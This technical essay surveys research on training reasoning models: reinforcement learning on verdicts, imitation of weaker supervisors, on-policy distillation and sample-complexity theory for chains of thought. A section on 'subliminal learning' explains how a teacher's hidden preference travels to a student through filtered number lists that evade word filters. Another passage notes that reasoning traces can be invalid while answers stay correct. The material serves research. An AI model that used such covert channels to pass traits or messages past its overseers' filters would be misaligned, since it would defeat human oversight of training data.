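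Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base model. These solutions were among the base model's more probable ones, and the researchers concluded that the base model already contained these lines of reasoning. This part of the evidence is thin because it covers two problems with 16 solutions each and uses perplexity, which averages over tokens. A solution with many predictable phrases can have low perplexity even if one decisive step is very improbable.

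A comparison with demonstrations fits their conclusion better. A student model trained on long solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the base model, however many attempts both were given, so the demonstrations evidently added something the base model could not readily produce.

### Lucky answers and excessive training

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes counting an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. It also argues that training on verdicts about answers encourages correct reasoning.

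Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school word problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and for five of six AIME problems. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Lucky answers probably inflate the base model's scores on some mathematics problems, but they can't explain all of the results.

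Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation: most of the standard method's training effort goes to problems that no longer affect pass@256. If one of eight attempts at a problem passes, the estimated pass rate is 12.5%, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to pass. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the student's probability on a few solutions. On two harder benchmarks, average accuracy with one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

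They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The student could learn from these problems because they scored each failure −1 and didn't subtract the group average, which still taught it to avoid the outputs it had tried. However, a student may still be able to solve a problem it has failed eight times, since one with a 5% pass rate fails eight times in a row 66% of the time.

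Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the student lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. So the student improved on some problems even though pass@256 fell overall. These improvements may be small, though, since a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

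The loss of coverage also seems to depend on the training objective. Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with the objective that gives more weight to rare successes and tested each on four mathematics benchmarks. In seven of the eight comparisons, the student solved more problems than both the base model and a student trained the standard way when each had many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a compatible result with a method that protects problems the student only sometimes solves, and most of the method's advantage came from not losing those problems.

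### From reliable steps to longer solutions

A student's chance of completing a task is the product of its success rates on the single steps, so training on short tasks could make longer ones achievable. If the student's success rate per step rises from 30% to 70%, its chance of completing five steps in a row rises from 0.24% to 17%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether training can produce this effect. They invented four algebraic systems that a model was unlikely to have seen. In one of them, the letters A to Z stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and the student adds triples of letters, starting again at 0 after 25, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The student trained only on single operations and then had to chain two to five of them.

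Before training, the models had failed some of these chained tasks in all 128 attempts. Afterwards, they solved 22.6% of those tasks at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. Training on the single operations also provided more information per verdict. A verdict carries 0.88 bits at a 30% pass rate, but only about 0.025 bits on a five-step task with a 0.24% pass rate. However, Llama and Gemma models became worse at some operations they had previously mastered.

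Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. The student could already perform every operation, and the chained solution had a positive probability from the start. But a student that needs hundreds of attempts can't use the solution in practice unless someone can check every attempt, which is why Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability.

Other work has found that students can also combine skills in arrangements they didn't train on. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training carried over to larger sets of numbers and to expressions with structures the student hadn't seen, although some deep, lopsided structures remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that the answer to one is an input to the next. Training on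 pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

*OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, found that students became much better at separate mathematical skills, but often not at problems that combined them. For example, training did not improve their results on problems that required both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Evidently, performing each step reliably is not enough when the student also has to discover how to combine the steps.

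The experiments' results may differ partly because their students started with different abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that verdict training mainly makes a student more reliable where it already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters on school word problems well within its ability. At the first checkpoint, it could already solve 94.5% of them within 256 attempts. By the last of 13 checkpoints, this had risen to 96.9%, and accuracy with one attempt had gone from 58.0% to 61.3%. The model's internal signals of reasoning mistakes hardly changed. That supports their view that training only made existing abilities more reliable, but problems this easy gave the model little opportunity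 to show new ones.

A small number of demonstrations may help a student solve problems that are too hard for it to learn from verdicts alone. Cai and colleagues identified problems that the student solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three stages, they trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, then returned to training on verdicts, using problems selected to suit its level. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base model, while ordinary verdict training lowered it by 0.5. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the worked solutions from that of the problem selection, but it suggests that training on verdicts can build on a solution once the student has seen a similar one.

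## Training on long outputs written by a weaker supervisor

A demonstration carries far more bits than a verdict, and the student receives them even if it never succeeds on its own. The information it receives from a written solution is the sum of the tokens' surprisals:

bits in a demonstration = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability the student assigned to token i given the preceding tokens. For the 2,000-token proof, the sum is 6,000 bits, as in the earlier example.

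The sum counts choices of wording and choices of method in the same way. If "hence" and "so" are equally probable, choosing between them carries one bit. Choosing between two equally probable lemmas also carries one bit, even if the chosen lemma doesn't help the proof.

The supervisor's mistakes also carry bits, and a strong student may give them the lowest probabilities in the text. Suppose the student gives the correct next token a probability of 90%, but the supervisor wrote a wrong token that the student gave 1%. The correct token would have carried 0.15 bits, while the wrong one carries 6.6. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that the less probable a token was to the student, the further the student moves towards it. In standard training, the gradient on the written token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. This is 0.99 for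 the wrong token and would have been 0.10 for the correct one. The stronger the student, the larger the share of the training signal that can come from the supervisor's mistakes and habits.

### Becoming a copy of the supervisor

The student's average surprisal at the supervisor's text has two parts:

average surprisal = entropy of the supervisor's text + divergence of the student from the supervisor

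Training can't change the first part. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which reaches zero only when the student gives every text the same probability as the supervisor does. With enough demonstrations, imitation therefore turns a sufficiently flexible student into a copy of its supervisor.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a student trained by several supervisors, each equally likely to answer any given input, can't beat the best of them, however much data it sees. The student learns the average of their probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores.

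A real student starts from its own prior and sees a limited number of demonstrations, so it may improve before it becomes a copy of the supervisor. The two-part code suggests that this improvement can end much sooner with demonstrations than with labels. Suppose the supervisor's habits take 5,000 bits to describe, as in the earlier example, and knowing them saves 500 bits on each 2,000-token demonstration. Copying the supervisor then becomes the shorter description after 10 demonstrations, compared with about 10,700 labels. A supervisor's writing habits probably take far more bits to describe than its labelling rule, but even at 500,000 bits, copying would become the shorter description after 1,000 demonstrations.

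Copying a weaker supervisor works poorly on long tasks because errors compound. If the supervisor has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, it completes a 20-step solution correctly only 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time. The other 64% of its demonstrations contain at least one mistake, and a model that copied the supervisor perfectly would fail just as often.

A student that copies its teacher imperfectly may do worse than the teacher. Thinking Machines notes that a student trained on a teacher's text practises only in situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. If a student that gets each step right 95% of the time can notice and repair half of its errors, its effective reliability per step rises to 97.5%, and its chance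 of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%.

### Averaging out random mistakes

The proof that a student can't beat its best supervisor assumes that the student samples from the probabilities it has learned. The student can instead sample at a temperature T below 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. This shifts probability from rare choices to likely ones.

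Suppose the student has learned to take the correct step 60% of the time and one particular wrong step 40% of the time. At the normal temperature of 1, it completes 20 steps correctly about once in 27,000 attempts. At a temperature of 0.1, it takes the correct step 98.3% of the time and completes all 20 correctly in 71% of attempts. The demonstrations already contained the information about which step was better, because the supervisor chose it more often.

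Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained three models with 50 million parameters to continue written records of games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1,500, well above any player they had learned from, but the third didn't surpass its players.

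Low temperature acts as a majority vote among the players, so it removes blunders that only some of them make. It raised the average estimated chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, with larger gains in a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated one who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble an error-prone 2,000-rated one. The moves in the 1,500 dataset were also less varied. The researchers claim only that the model removes errors, not that it finds solutions beyond human experts.

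The vote can work even if every supervisor is usually wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, each with a random set of false beliefs. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. About 20 experts agreed on each true fact, while the other 80 held many different false beliefs about it. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

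When most demonstrations share a mistake, always taking the most common step lowers the student's success rate instead of raising it. Suppose 70% of demonstrations make the same error at one step of a 20-step solution, and the other 19 steps are each correct 95% of the time. A student that samples at normal temperature gets the whole solution right 11% of the time. A student that always takes the most common step gets the other 19 steps right but always makes the shared error, so it never succeeds.

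Abreu and colleagues describe another way a student can avoid its experts' shared misconceptions. If experts write mostly about what they know, the student sees more correct statements than wrong ones on each subject, even if most experts would be wrong about it. With only one supervisor, no other expert can cover the subjects it doesn't know.

### Storing a lesson in 13 parameters

If much of a demonstration's information concerns wording, a student should need more capacity to learn from demonstrations than from verdicts. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* by making that capacity extremely small. Their method, TinyLoRA, shrinks LoRA's add-ons by building them from each weight matrix's main directions and fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only a few numbers that control the add-ons, and all the layers can share these numbers.

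Researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, using either verdicts on its own answers or written solutions to imitate.

| Parameters trained | Accuracy after training on verdicts | Accuracy after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each take up 208 bits. The training run set their values using 90,000 verdicts, from four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. At pass rates between 76% and 91%, those verdicts carry roughly 39,000 to 72,000 bits, so the parameters could store well under 1% of that information.

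The two counts measure different things. A verdict mostly reflects how hard the problem was and whether the attempt was lucky, and it carries only a little information about which values of the 13 parameters work best. The run therefore needed many verdicts to find a 208-bit description of the change. Recovering the change from those bits also requires the model and the fixed random matrices.

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between the two methods by what the student has to store under each. Over many attempts, the features of an answer that matter for success correlate with passing verdicts, while irrelevant ones vary at random and cancel out. A demonstration doesn't show which features matter, so a student trained by imitation has to try to store both the method and the wording. Imitation worked best with at least a million parameters. The written solutions also came from outside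 the model, whereas the verdicts were about its own text. The researchers acknowledge that imitation might behave differently on text the model had written itself, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the type of signal from the source of the text.

The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain too. The paper's text puts the untrained model at 76%, but its results table lists the same model at 88.2% and the 3-billion-parameter version at 76.0%. The table takes its untrained scores from another study, whose test conditions may have differed. If 88.2% is the right baseline, training 13 parameters raised the score by about 3 percentage points instead of 15, and imitation made the model worse.

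Results on other tests suggest the effect is real. Training 13 parameters on harder problems from MATH raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%.

Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Llama models responded less, reaching 85% on GSM8K with 500 parameters and barely improving with fewer than five. The researchers also suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

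### Long reasoning from much weaker models

If the student mainly needs a different style, a weak supervisor may be able to demonstrate it. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used small Qwen2.5 models that had already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on verdicts. They had these models write long solutions, or reasoning traces, to MATH problems, then trained larger Qwen2.5 models to imitate the traces.

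The table shows the results on MATH for a student with 7 billion parameters and teachers with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion. On their own, the teachers scored 32.2% and 59.0%.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter student | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| All traces from the 0.5-billion teacher | 52.0% |
| Its traces with correct answers only | 69.2% |
| All traces from the 1.5-billion teacher | 71.2% |
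| Its traces with wrong answers only | 70.2% |
| Its traces with correct answers only | 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts | 80.2% |

Training on traces from a slightly less accurate teacher raised the student's accuracy by 11 percentage points. When trained only on the correct traces, the student did almost as well as it did after its own reinforcement learning. Traces from a much weaker teacher lowered its accuracy by 8 points unless the researchers removed those with wrong answers.

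Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to the structure of the reasoning, which they consider more important than the teacher's size or accuracy. A teacher with 32 billion parameters but no reasoning training raised the student only to 67.2%, less than a reasoning-trained teacher with 1.5 billion parameters did. In one example, the student gave a wrong answer in 307 tokens before training. The weak teacher's solution took 1,038 tokens and was well organized but contained numerical errors. After training, the student wrote a similar solution of 984 tokens and got the answer right.

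Correct answers influenced these results in two ways. First, the filter required the correct answer to each problem, which a supervisor who can't solve or check the problem wouldn't have. The filter supplies at most one bit per trace on average, yet it raised the student's score by 8 points with one teacher and by 17 with the other. Second, even the unfiltered traces came from teachers trained with verdicts based on correct answers. The experiment shows that a small model can pass on what it learned from reliable verdicts, but not what a supervisor without them could achieve.

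### Separating the form from the content

Training on traces with wrong answers raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average over five benchmarks from 30.7% to 43.8%, and training on traces with correct answers raised it to 50.8%. The first gain is about two thirds of the second, but this ratio doesn't measure how much of the gain came from form, because a trace with a wrong answer can be mostly correct. If a solution has 20 steps and each is right 95% of the time, solutions with at least one mistake have 1.6 mistakes on average, so 92% of their steps are still right. The wrong traces also probably came from harder problems.

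Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and damaged their form and content separately. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the altered versions. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
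| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Other traces, all with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

The researchers conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The first claim is well supported, since the gain vanished when they shuffled the steps. Training on polished final solutions, without the dead ends and corrections that came before them, was worse than no training, which fits the earlier point that a student has to learn to recover from mistakes.

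The claim about content is too strong, because wrong answers reduced the model's gain by a third and random digits reduced it by almost half. However, some of these differences may be noise, since two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems.

The student's tolerance of random digits may also come from averaging. When random digits replace 70% of the originals, the right digit still appears in 37% of places, because a tenth of the replacements are right by chance. Each wrong digit appears in only 7%, so the right digit is still the most common. The student's prior also favours correct arithmetic. When all the digits are random, every digit is equally common, and the student learns to write nonsense. Systematic mistakes could do much more damage at a lower rate.

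Models can answer correctly even when their reasoning is badly damaged. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models were trained on school-level problems, each paired with the reasoning for an unrelated problem. They still answered 82% of problems like those in training correctly, but never wrote a valid line of reasoning. The models may have done useful computation that didn't appear in the text, so a trace's usefulness as training data is weak evidence that its steps are true.

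### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation keeps the large number of bits in a demonstration but applies them to the student's own text. The student writes an output, and a teacher model calculates how probable it would have found each token. Each token's score is

log₂ (teacher's probability ÷ student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 1%, the score is −5.6 bits, and training makes the token less probable. If both gave it the same probability, the score is zero. The negative of this score, averaged over the student's own outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training system, states that the two models must divide text into the same tokens.

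When a teacher scores every token, a 2,000-token proof receives 2,000 scores instead of one verdict. Thinking Machines compares this to having a chess coach grade every move instead of learning only who won. In one of its examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for their melting. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

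The additional information can greatly reduce the computing needed for training. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team, whose 8-billion-parameter model reached 67.6% on the 2024 AIME problems after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. With a stronger teacher scoring each token, it reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours. The student is also trained on its own mistakes, so its errors compound less than in ordinary imitation.

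Many of the additional bits still concern wording. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) found that differences in phrasing or formatting can receive large scores even when the student and teacher express the same mathematical idea. More importantly, the training fully succeeds only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the method's two main uses assume a teacher at least as capable as the student.

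Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters to train a student with 7 billion. The student initially scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, while the teacher scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Training on the teacher's per-token scores lowered the student's score to about 50%.

They then changed the signal to pass on only what reinforcement learning had altered in the teacher:

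log₂ (teacher's probability after reinforcement learning ÷ its probability before)

Suppose the student gives a useful step a probability of 60%, and reinforcement learning has raised the teacher's probability for it from 10% to 30%. Ordinary scoring gives −1 bit, because the teacher's probability is half the student's. The new signal gives +1.6 bits, because the teacher's probability has tripled. Training with this signal and the same teacher raised the student's score from 56.7% to 63.1%. The score of a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

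The subtraction removes preferences the small model had before it learned from verdicts. In theory, if the teacher's reinforcement learning found the best trade-off between reward and staying close to its starting point, this ratio equals the reward, apart from a scale factor and a constant for each problem. So the useful part of the signal comes from the verdicts, and most of the teacher's other preferences only interfere with it.

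A stronger teacher can also make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles and made the 1.5-billion-parameter model the student. When the version of that model from before reinforcement learning scored the student's tokens, the student fell back almost exactly to the earlier version's level. A slightly stronger 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family had nearly the same effect, apparently because its token probabilities on the student's text resembled those of the earlier version. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its scores will help. The scores also became less reliable further into a long output, where the additional information would be most useful.

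### Information that nobody intended to send

Long outputs can also carry information about the model that wrote them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed outputs that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

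The lists can easily carry such a message. If each contains ten numbers at about 10 bits each, 10,000 lists hold a million bits. Identifying the preferred animal out of 1,000 takes 10 bits, a hundred-thousandth of the total. The lists can encode this preference through slight changes in how often certain numbers appear, which a filter that looks for words won't find.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when both models shared a base model, a condition that *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) restates. They theorize that when student and teacher start from the same weights, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the teacher's preference acts like a fixed shift in its internal activations and the student learns a similar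 shift because this helps it predict the numbers.

Later experiments have given mixed results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the LoRA rank and on using the same system prompt in training and testing, and that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of Pythia, a small model.

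Tang and colleagues also found that the effect doesn't require a shared base model but is much stronger with one. When teacher and student came from the same base model, 97% of students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did. Among those students, the median increase over the matching control was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had been pre-trained on data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median increase to 0.8 points.

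A weak supervisor and a strong student usually differ in size, so they can't start from the same weights. When the student trains on lists of numbers, this should make the effect small. But some versions of on-policy distillation compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only for the one the student wrote, so the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for words that neither model writes. Tang and colleagues tested such a version and found that a 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed on its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model they tried, up to 2.8 billion parameters. When they used only the teacher's most probable tokens and excluded animal names from the scores, almost none of the preference reached a 410-million-parameter student.

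## Theorems on learning from final answers and from whole chains of reasoning

A 2,000-token solution carries far more bits than its final answer, but a student doesn't always need fewer examples to learn from whole solutions than from final answers. Learning theorists have worked out how many examples the student needs in each case, using a simplified model of text generation.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, introduced a model in which a rule takes any string of tokens and outputs one more token. Starting from a prompt, the rule runs T times, and each output is added to the string before the next run. The T new tokens are the chain, and the last of them is the answer. For instance, a rule might write running totals for a list of numbers and end with the sum. The same rule runs at every step, just as a language model uses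 the same weights for every token.

The student knows the set F of possible rules, but not which one is right. It trains either on prompts with final answers or on prompts with whole chains. In both cases, the test is whether it gives the right final answer to a new prompt.

Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained student answers at most a fraction ε of new prompts wrongly. The guarantee holds for every rule in F and every source of prompts, as long as the training and test prompts come from the same source.

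### Counting the rules

If F is finite, this many examples are enough:

(ln |F| + ln (1/δ)) ÷ ε

Suppose the student picks any rule that fits all the training answers. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of prompts fits m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since there are at most |F| such rules, the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below |F| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula.

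With 2^100 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are 69.3 and 3.0, so the student needs about 1,450 examples. Joshi and colleagues state the bound with an extra factor of 2, which gives about 2,900. The chain length T doesn't appear in the bound. Each rule gives one answer per prompt, however many steps it runs, so longer chains don't add possibilities.

Identifying one of 2^100 rules takes only 100 bits, while 1,450 yes-or-no answers could carry up to 1,450 bits. The student needs that many answers because, as with the two film-review rules earlier, random examples rarely show that a nearly correct rule is wrong.

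The formula is less useful for large networks. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained take up 208 bits, so they have at most 2^208 settings. If one setting solved every problem, about 2,940 examples would be enough to find a good one. For all 7.6 billion parameters of the same model, at 16 bits each, the formula gives 1.7 trillion examples.

### Infinitely many rules

Some infinite sets of rules are easy to learn. One such set contains the rules that output "yes" for every number above some cut-off. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, but a few examples are enough to locate the right one approximately.

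The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures the size of such sets. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single number "yes" or "no", but no cut-off gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger. Ordinary yes-or-no learning with a set of VC dimension d takes a number of examples proportional to (d + ln (1/δ)) ÷ ε, so d takes the place of ln |F|.

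For chains of binary tokens, let d be the VC dimension of the one-step rules. Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of final answers needed grows at most in proportion to d × T, apart from factors that depend on ε and δ. They also constructed sets of rules that need this many. For these sets, any student given fewer than dT/2 final answers has at least an 80% chance of being wrong on a quarter or more of the prompts. For whole chains, their bound grows only with d × log T.

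Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, answered most of the remaining open questions. They proved that the number of examples needed to learn from whole chains doesn't depend on T, while the number needed to learn from final answers can grow at almost any rate from constant to proportional to T.

One of their constructions shows where the difference comes from. Each rule has a hidden sequence of binary digits. If the string so far matches the start of the sequence, the rule outputs the next digit, and otherwise it outputs 0. These rules have a VC dimension of 1.

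Suppose T is 1,000 and the hidden sequence starts with 1,000 zeros, followed by 1,000 unknown digits. Given a prompt of 300 zeros, the rule generates the next 1,000 digits of the sequence, and its final answer is the 300th unknown digit. The answers to the 1,000 possible prompts are therefore unrelated, and each answer carries one bit about its own prompt only. If the prompts are random, the student needs about 2,300 examples to see 90% of the answers, and it gets about 95% right if it guesses the rest.

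The whole chain for the prompt of 300 zeros contains the first 300 unknown digits, which are the answers to that prompt and every shorter one. With 29 random chains, there is a 95% chance that at least one starts from more than 900 zeros and so reveals over 90% of the answers. If T and the number of unknown digits were ten times as large, the student would need about 23,000 final answers but still only 29 chains.

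To get slower growth, Hanneke and colleagues limit where the unknown digits can be. If they can appear only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, any 10,000 consecutive positions contain at most 100 unknown digits, and the number of final answers needed grows with the square root of T. These results are consistent with the formula for finite sets, because 1,000 unknown digits mean 2^1,000 possible rules.

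### Why longer chains don't need more examples

A longer chain gives the student more chances to make a mistake, but it also contains more training data. A chain of T tokens provides T examples of the one-step rule, so m chains provide mT examples. We might then expect an error rate of about d/(mT) per token. The chance of at least one mistake over T tokens would be about d/m, which doesn't depend on T.

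This cancellation requires the same rule at every step. In an earlier model by Malach (2023), each step has its own rule, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T even when the learner sees whole chains.

The argument is also approximate, because the tokens of a chain aren't independent. A student that picks any rule that fits all the chains may need log T times as many examples. The proofs that remove the dependence on T use more elaborate students. Hanneke and colleagues select a few chains from which a majority vote of several rules can reproduce all the others. Their bound includes an extra factor that can be exponential in d.

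*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed this factor and proved that learning to write the whole chain takes no more examples, up to a constant, than learning to predict a single token. However, Li's method has to consider every chain that the possible rules could produce for the training prompts and for each new prompt, which isn't practical.

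*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reached the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method. The student learns several rules, each from a random resample of the chains, and decides every token by a vote among them. For chains of 2,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, 17 rules are enough. The vote works because most of the rules are right at each step of most chains, even if different rules fail at different steps. The proof's constant is at least 87,000, so the theorem shows how the number of chains grows but doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many a student needs.

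### How well a chain exposes a wrong rule

For a finite set of rules, the formula gives the same number of examples for chains as for final answers. The formula leaves out part of the benefit of chains, because a wrong rule can give a right answer. For example, a student that always picks the number with fewer digits would correctly answer that 8.9 is larger than 8.10, but its chain would reveal the mistake.

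Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure this benefit in *CoT Information*, where CoT stands for "chain of thought". For a rule whose answers are wrong on more than a share ε of prompts, let q be the probability that both its chain and its answer match the right ones on a random prompt. The surprisal of such a match is −log₂ q. CoT information, written I below, is the smallest surprisal among all such rules.

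A rule with surprisal I or more fits m random chains with a probability of at most 2^(−mI). The same argument as before then gives

number of chains = (log₂ |F| + log₂ (1/δ)) ÷ I.

The table applies this to 2^100 rules, again with ε = δ = 0.05.

| Share of prompts on which the hardest wrong rule to detect differs in its chain or answer | CoT information | Chains needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 bits | 1,410 |
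| 50% | 1 bit | 105 |
| 90% | 3.3 bits | 32 |
| 99% | 6.6 bits | 16 |

In the second row, each chain halves the number of wrong rules, so the student needs about 100 chains to find the right rule and a few more to be confident.

The number of examples a student needs depends on the wrong rule that is hardest to detect. Suppose one rule always reasons correctly but copies out the wrong answer on slightly more than 5% of prompts. The student can't rule it out any faster from whole chains than from final answers, so it needs about 1,410 examples even if every other wrong rule is easy to detect. A solution can therefore carry 6,000 bits of surprisal but only 0.07 bits of CoT information.

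Altabaa and colleagues also prove lower bounds based on CoT information. In simulations with simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, the number of examples needed closely matched their predictions.

### Final verdicts and step verdicts

In verdict training, the student writes the chains and a judge scores them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare giving a score for every step with giving only the sum of those scores for the whole attempt. They assume that the collection of attempts is fixed and that each step's score depends only on the current situation and the choice made there.

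The method looks for step scores that add up to the observed totals, then trains the student as if the judge had given those scores. Suppose an attempt consists of setting 20 switches, each with one right position, and its total is the number set correctly. Totals for about 20 suitably different settings give enough equations to work out every right position, so the student doesn't need to see the one fully correct setting among the 1,048,576 possible ones.

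The theorem's coverage condition is that the attempts must include the choices that good behaviour requires. For each choice in each situation, one can divide how often good behaviour makes that choice by how often the collected attempts do. The coverage ratio C is the largest of these ratios. If the attempts set every switch at random, C is 2, because good behaviour makes the right choice every time and the attempts make it half the time.

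With n attempts and |R| possible scoring rules, the error in estimating the average total for a given way of behaving is, up to a constant, at most

T^(3/2) × √(C × ln (|R|/δ) ÷ n).

The main difficulty in the proof is that errors in the estimated step scores might cancel out in the collected attempts but not in new ones. Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen much in situations that the attempts reach often. If the errors before such a situation varied widely, the errors in the total scores would too, and the estimated scores wouldn't fit the data.

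Final totals are therefore no harder to learn from than step scores, apart from a factor that is polynomial in T. But learning from either can require many attempts if C is large, and C is usually very large for a language model. The model chooses each token based on all the text so far, so by the last token the "situation" is almost the whole proof. Jia and colleagues note that C then becomes the ratio for complete outputs.

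The ratio C must be at least 1/p, where p is the student's pass rate, because correct proofs make up a share p of the student's attempts but 100% of the outputs under good behaviour. It follows that log₂ C is at least the number of selection bits. In the earlier 20-step example, where the student gets each step right half the time, C is at least about a million. The coverage condition therefore already includes the number of attempts that search needs, which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

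Even if a judge marks every step of each finished attempt, the student still needs a very large number of attempts when the right choice at each step depends on the path so far. Only one attempt in 524,288 gets the first 19 steps right and so provides information about the last step. Waiting for a fully correct attempt takes only twice as long as waiting for one of these. In the earlier example, about 40 steps were enough only because the judge checked each one before the student went on.

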